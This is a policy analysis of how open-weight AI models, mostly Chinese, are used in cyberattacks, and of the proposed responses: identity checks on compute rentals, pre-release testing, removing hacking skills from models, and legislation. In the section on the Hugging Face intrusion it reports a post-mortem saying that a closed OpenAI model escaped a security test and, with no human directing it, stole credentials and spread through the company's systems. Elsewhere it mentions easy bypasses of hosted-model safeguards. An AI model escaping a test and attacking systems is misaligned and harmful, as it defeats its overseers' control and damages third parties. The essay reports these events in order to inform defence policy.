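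Talos and OALABS found those safeguards easy to get around, so the accounts partly conflict. The models' ages may be part of the reason. The OALABS attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old by the time of the report, and Anthropic has since added automatic blocking of the most harmful cyber requests to its most capable models. An attacker who wants to use the newest hosted models may now face more resistance than the OALABS attacker did.

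Saxe's claim that private models are now good enough is easier to defend. Uren argues that the OALABS attacker could have achieved the same level of automation with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that can run locally, and OALABS suggests Kimi. Both are untested estimates. But in AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, the Claude model this attacker used, so a model on a private server could plausibly have done the same work.

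Events since June fit Saxe's prediction only in part. He would have expected Google's discovery of local models in exploit_agent and the NCSC's remark about cheap open models. But the timing of the rise in attacks has another explanation. The FBI says that attackers have been using ARTEX, an open-source program for automated security testing, since at least August, and such programs can work with many models. Stolen AI accounts have also become more expensive, which would be odd if attackers were abandoning hosted models in large numbers. GLM-5.2 has probably removed a real risk for some cautious attackers, but fear of logs does not seem to have been the main thing holding most attackers back.

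### What Western companies stop seeing

Lee is more concerned with governments' hackers than with criminals. He argues that the spread of Chinese models changes who can see an attacker, because the companies behind those models do not report on the crimes people commit with them. An American company may notice a state-linked group using Claude or Gemini and warn the victims, but it loses that opportunity when the group switches to DeepSeek.

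Tom Uren made an early version of this argument in *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers*, published on the website Lawfare in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Google had just reported that more than 20 China-backed groups were using Gemini for tasks such as reconnaissance and translation. Uren thought a capable Chinese model would cause a "loss of visibility" for Google's threat researchers, though he did not expect it to transform the groups' work.

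The evidence has to show much less to support Lee's argument than Saxe's. The attackers Saxe describes escape logging only if they run the model themselves or trust someone who promises not to keep records. The state hackers Lee describes can use DeepSeek's ordinary hosted service, because American investigators have almost no way to get records held in China. The Zhuhai case therefore supports Lee even though the hacker did not run a model privately. A Chinese state group also has little to fear from DeepSeek's logs, because Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

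Model providers can still see some of what attackers do. Slime22 chose Claude Code for a break-in, and exploit_agent's operator was still paying for, or stealing, access to frontier models. State hackers will probably keep using Western models as long as these are better at the hardest tasks. But they may do the routine work on Chinese models, and a provider that sees only an occasional difficult question will find it harder to recognise the operation behind it.

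Defenders also have other ways to learn about these groups. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs without help from DeepSeek, and the Zhuhai hacker's own agent exposed the whole operation through a mistake that a person might not have made. Lee describes how the US Justice Department seized the domains behind QScan, a scanning platform, and QTRouter, a traffic relay, in August 2026. A contractor group had used both tools against targets including NASA and the US Senate, and its employer's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and army. People designed QScan years before AI agents could do such work, so prompt logs would have done little to stop it.

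But the contractor group had been operating since May 2018, whereas Anthropic publicly described the espionage campaign on Claude Code in November 2025, two months after the attacks. Two cases can't establish how much faster investigators work when they can read the prompts, and Anthropic could watch this attack because it ran on Anthropic's own product. It would lose that advantage if a state group moved the same work to DeepSeek, whether or not the group rented a server.

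## Proposals for narrowing the gap, and the disputes about them

Nobody can recall the copies of GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models that attackers have already downloaded. Governments and companies can still make those copies harder to run unnoticed, test or weaken future models before release, and help defenders. Most of these measures affect only one of the routes attackers can use, so much of the dispute is about which route they would switch to.

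### Extending identity checks

The obvious starting point is the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal, which would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, even for the smallest rentals, and supervise their foreign resellers. But a host in London with its own servers could have ignored it. Wider checks would work only if allied governments adopted similar rules, as they did for banks.

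The case for checking every small rental is weaker because the check costs more relative to the rental price. If a check cost the provider $2 (an invented figure), the expense would be negligible on an eight-chip server rented at about $800 a day, but it would use up 40% of the first month's revenue from a $5-a-month web server. The provider would also have to keep a copy of the customer's passport secure, even if the server only hosted a bakery's website. Customers would lose some time and privacy, and people without accepted documents might lose access.

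Governments could instead require checks only for rentals of data-centre AI chips, with no minimum size.

| Who has to pass a check | Attacker renting eight AI chips | Attacker running a small model on a cheap server | Bakery with a website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with very large training runs | No | No | No |
| Anyone renting a data-centre AI chip | Yes | No | No |
| Anyone renting a server | Yes | Yes | Yes |

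Checking everyone who rents an AI chip seems the best compromise if the main worry is models like GLM-5.3. It would miss attackers who are content with a weak model, and regulators would have to keep the list of chips up to date.

Critics object that attackers would simply move to providers that don't check. Police have seen other criminal services recover from disruption. Uren writes that they disrupted Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware, in May 2024, but it reappeared by October. Two similar services came back within three and six months. Criminals also moved from disrupted services to a password stealer called Rhadamanthys, until police took that down too. But the security company Proofpoint found that criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around new tools, and that sellers became more suspicious of their customers. Identity checks would probably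 also cause delay and expense without keeping attackers out permanently. The delay might be longer, since eight AI chips are harder to replace than malware.

If Saxe is right that a black market will form around private models, a few sellers will run the models for many customers. Checks could then have a larger effect than one would expect from the number of attackers, because each seller needs a lot of chips and would have to get them from riskier or more expensive hosts. A seller could instead break into a verified company's cloud account, in which case the checks would have shifted the cost to that innocent company.

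The November 2026 export rule could be a model for reaching providers abroad. It requires overseas data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule applies to very large amounts of computing, but the United States could attach a lighter identity check to the same chips at any scale. It would have less power to enforce this check on chips already sold, and none on chips made in China.

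Proposals in Congress have become milder. An early draft bill dated 11 January (U.S. Congress, 2026) would have required American infrastructure providers to verify all their foreign customers and pass some of the results to intelligence agencies. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). At present, a company that does so may break the law, because it generally can't give customers' records to the government on its own initiative.

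In the same announcement, Moolenaar said the bill would require companies to verify their users' identities, a much stronger measure than the voluntary reporting the announcement describes. Permission to report helps only when a company already suspects something. It would do little about a host that never asks for a name, or about a ransomware group with no link to a foreign adversary. It would also let a company hand over the records of an innocent foreign customer without a court order.

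### Securing the machines and accounts that attackers steal

Stricter checks on renting give attackers more reason to steal, so governments that introduce them should also help owners protect what attackers would steal.

The developers of programs for running models can do some of this with little effort. Ollama's developers, for example, could build in a login and refuse outside connections until the owner sets one up. This would take honest users a minute or two. But it would protect existing machines only when their owners updated the program, and the owners of forgotten servers are the least likely to do that.

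Somebody therefore has to warn the owners. A national cybersecurity agency could start with the machines in its own country that appear most often in scans, since an attacker can rely on these. The agency would usually have only an internet address, so the internet provider would have to pass the warning to its customer. Governments could require providers to do this without revealing the customer's name to anyone. Some owners would ignore the warning, and a Western agency would have little influence over the many machines in China.

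Authorities sometimes clean up infected machines themselves. Uren reports that in June 2026 Dutch police removed malware and hidden access from 14,971 websites that criminals were using to infect visitors. The same month, Canada's intelligence service got a court warrant to remove malware from Canadian devices. An exposed model server is a harder case because it usually has no malware to remove. Authorities would have to change a setting that the owner may have chosen deliberately, and a court should be more reluctant to allow that.

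Spending alerts catch thieves who spend quickly much sooner than those who spend slowly. A thief who runs up $100,000 a day on a stolen account for a hosted model would set off a $1,000 alert in about 14 minutes. One who starts an eight-chip server at $800 a day would take 30 hours to reach it. Someone also has to read the alert. If it arrives on Friday evening and goes unread for 60 hours, the first thief will have spent $250,000. A hard limit would stop both thieves automatically, but it could also shut down a shop's chatbot on its busiest day. Cloud companies could set a modest limit by default and let customers raise it after confirming the request with a second person.

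Cancelling stolen credentials quickly also depends on having someone available. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder stole credentials from the company and moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Few small organisations can afford to have responders always on call. Keys that expire automatically after a few hours may protect them better, although programmers find these less convenient than permanent keys.

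These measures have fewer opponents than identity checks because they mostly help the people who have to carry them out. But exposed servers mainly run weak models, so closing them would probably reduce spam and fraud more than serious break-ins. Better protection for cloud accounts matters more against groups like UNC6508.

### Testing and weakening models before release

Testing a model before its developer publishes the weights can at least help defenders learn what it will be able to do. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on tests done between those dates. K3 averaged 17 steps on the 32-step simulated network, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3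 completes simulated network attack*.

The two institutes could warn people about K3, but they had no power to stop a Chinese company from publishing it. Eleven days is also very little time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai gave vetted security partners about two weeks with GLM-5.3. A bank might use two weeks to check its most important systems, but most organisations would barely have started.

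The American system of voluntary review concentrates on closed models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers of frontier models to submit them to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the review reportedly did not cover open-weight models. This focus makes some sense because closed models are stronger and new dangers tend to appear in them first, but closed models can also be fixed after release. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of widely applicable ways to bypass the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and xAI and Google can still repair those safeguards, whereas testing an open-weight model after its release is too late to change anything.

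Developers can also try to make the model worse at hacking, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising as training continued, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later stage, where the model learns by attempting tasks. Moonshot removed both for the public release but kept ordinary coding exercises.

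Moonshot then ran the same in-house test on the released model and on a version trained without the cuts. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target with the software's usual protections on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

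| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the attack material doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But the model still improved on K3 by 47.7 percentage points, only about a sixth less than the 57.2 points it would have gained without the cuts.

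Most of the remaining hacking ability probably comes from being good at programming. Nathan Lambert had guessed this at Interconnects, writing that a model could learn most of these abilities by becoming superhuman at coding. Similarly, Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws, but the model also more than doubled its predecessor's score at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not intended. A developer who wanted to remove much more of the hacking ability might have to make the model a worse programmer, which few customers would want.

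The cuts do not seem to have hurt the performance of Moonshot's model much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This gives other developers good reason to make similar cuts and, as Moonshot did, to publish results with and without them. An attacker can undo some of the effect by retraining the model on attack material, or choose V4.1-Flash, which scored higher. The benefit therefore depends on whether other developers make similar cuts.

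Moonshot's justification is that it doesn't want open weights to extend what any AI can do in cyberattacks. It says K3.1 Pro is still weaker at cyberattacks than closed models released at least three months earlier. It adds that defenders can use open-weight models to check old software that seldom gets a security review. The principle is reasonable for a single developer, but it allows open-weight models to become steadily more dangerous as long as closed ones do so first.

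De Gregorio proposes controlling particular abilities, such as reliably building exploits for critical flaws, instead of whole models. One suggestion is to publish most of a model and license the sensitive parts to verified users. De Gregorio accepts that this is technically difficult. The results for K3.1 Pro suggest it may be very difficult, since the dangerous part of the model doesn't seem to be separate from the useful part.

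### Giving defenders the best models first

Saxe and Uren think governments put too much effort into keeping capable models away from attackers. Saxe complained in June 2026 that the United States was denying defenders Anthropic's Mythos, which runs on private servers where staff watch for misuse around the clock, while attackers could download GLM-5.2. On 12 June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026). Such an order also affects defenders in allied countries and foreign employees of American security companies.

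Saxe wants companies' security departments and the firms that sell them security products to have the strongest models, even if attackers sometimes get access too. His main evidence is that defenders fixed flaws found by frontier models far faster than attackers exploited new ones. Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argues that governments should prepare for a time when everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He wants them to spend less effort on safeguards and export bans and more on improving the security of government and private systems.

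Others think even a temporary delay is worth a lot. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told TechCrunch that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware group can. He concludes that developers shouldn't publish models with dangerous abilities. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar warning after GLM-5.3's launch, though OpenAI competes with its developer, Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the misuse risk from open-weight models "persistent and irreversible", according to The Decoder.

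Suppose 600 hospitals each install security updates once every six months, with their dates spread evenly. A closed model finds a flaw in software they all use, and the maker publishes a fix immediately. Attackers can exploit the flaw only when an open-weight model catches up. If that takes four months, 400 hospitals will have installed the fix by then, and each further month of delay protects another 100.

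But the delay protects those hospitals only because someone used the closed model to find the flaw and fix it. If no defender had access, all 600 would still be vulnerable after four months. Saxe is right that defenders need access, but his willingness to let attackers in is much harder to defend, because an attacker with the closed model would not need to wait for the open-weight one. Verified access for defenders, which OpenAI and Anthropic already offer, keeps some of the delay and lets more defenders use that time. It works less well for small hospitals, which may have nobody with time to apply.

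Uren's account of police operations is also slightly at odds with his view that denial can't work. He compares disrupting criminal services to mowing a lawn, which is worth doing even though the grass grows back. The same reasoning could support keeping the best hacking models from attackers for a few months at a time.

Lambert took a middle position at Interconnects, calling a gap of 6 to 18 months between closed and open-weight models a good balance between safety and openness. AISI has since put the gap at 4 to 7 months, which makes that balance look less safe. Lambert opposed a general ban on open-weight models because it would leave other countries to build the leading ones. He also thought it untenable for everyone to depend on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure.

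### The defenders who needed an open-weight model

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best example of why defenders want open weights. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent, uploaded a dataset that made one of the company's machines run hostile code. It then collected passwords and access keys and spread to other systems, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze this log with leading hosted AI models. The log contained real attack commands and code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and, in a few hours, reconstructed what had happened and identified which credentials the intruder had touched. This work would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log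 outside the company.

Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack, and did not know at the time which model was behind it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) identifies the attacker as a closed OpenAI model that had escaped from a security test, with no human directing it.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit. Hugging Face says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

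Verified access to hosted models could keep defenders' requests from being blocked, if the defenders had enrolled beforehand. But they would still have to send an attacker's data, and possibly live passwords, to another company during an emergency. Like attackers, some defenders will want a private model so that they don't have to share data with another company.

Identity checks on renting AI chips would do little to hinder a company investigating a break-in, since it has nothing to hide from its compute provider. It should open the account in advance, because a two-day check would be a serious problem during an attack. Weakening models before release may not hurt such investigations either. Reading a log of someone else's exploits requires less skill than building new ones, and GLM-5.2 read logs well despite being far behind the leading closed models at exploitation.

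### What Congress and the European Union are doing

The *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is the bill that would most directly affect compute providers. It was introduced on 30 June as H.R. 9546 and will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) notes that this bill is one of dozens on AI. Most of the prominent ones are about AI developers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The company could shut down the model on its own hosted service, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

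Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The power to block models could matter a great deal for American open-weight models, because the government could act before the weights came out. It could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights in China.

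Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. De Gregorio criticises an earlier Californian bill that would have required developers to take "reasonable care" against critical risks. Developers of open-weight models can't see or control what users do, so such a broad duty favours companies that keep their weights private. Supporters of liability might answer that developers who can't control a dangerous model should think harder before publishing it.

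None of these proposals looks likely to become law soon. In September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 18 November, Democrats boycotted a Senate committee meeting on technology and cybersecurity bills, which left the fate of even several bipartisan bills uncertain (Johnson, 2026, *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*).

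De Gregorio explains that the European Union's existing AI Act applies to any model made available in the EU, so a Chinese company can come under it by publishing weights on Hugging Face. Free and open-source models are exempt from most of the Act's duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", in which case developers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and protect it against theft. If "open-source" includes publishing the training data, most open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption, but if it doesn't, some risky models may escape scrutiny.

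Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* reports that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers give a developer that wants European customers a good reason to test its model before publishing it. They have much less effect on a model that has already been published, because the Commission might get the official copy removed from European sites, but an attacker could download another one elsewhere.

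The AI Act also doesn't require companies that rent out servers to identify their customers. The Act changes very little for someone running a downloaded model on a rented European machine.
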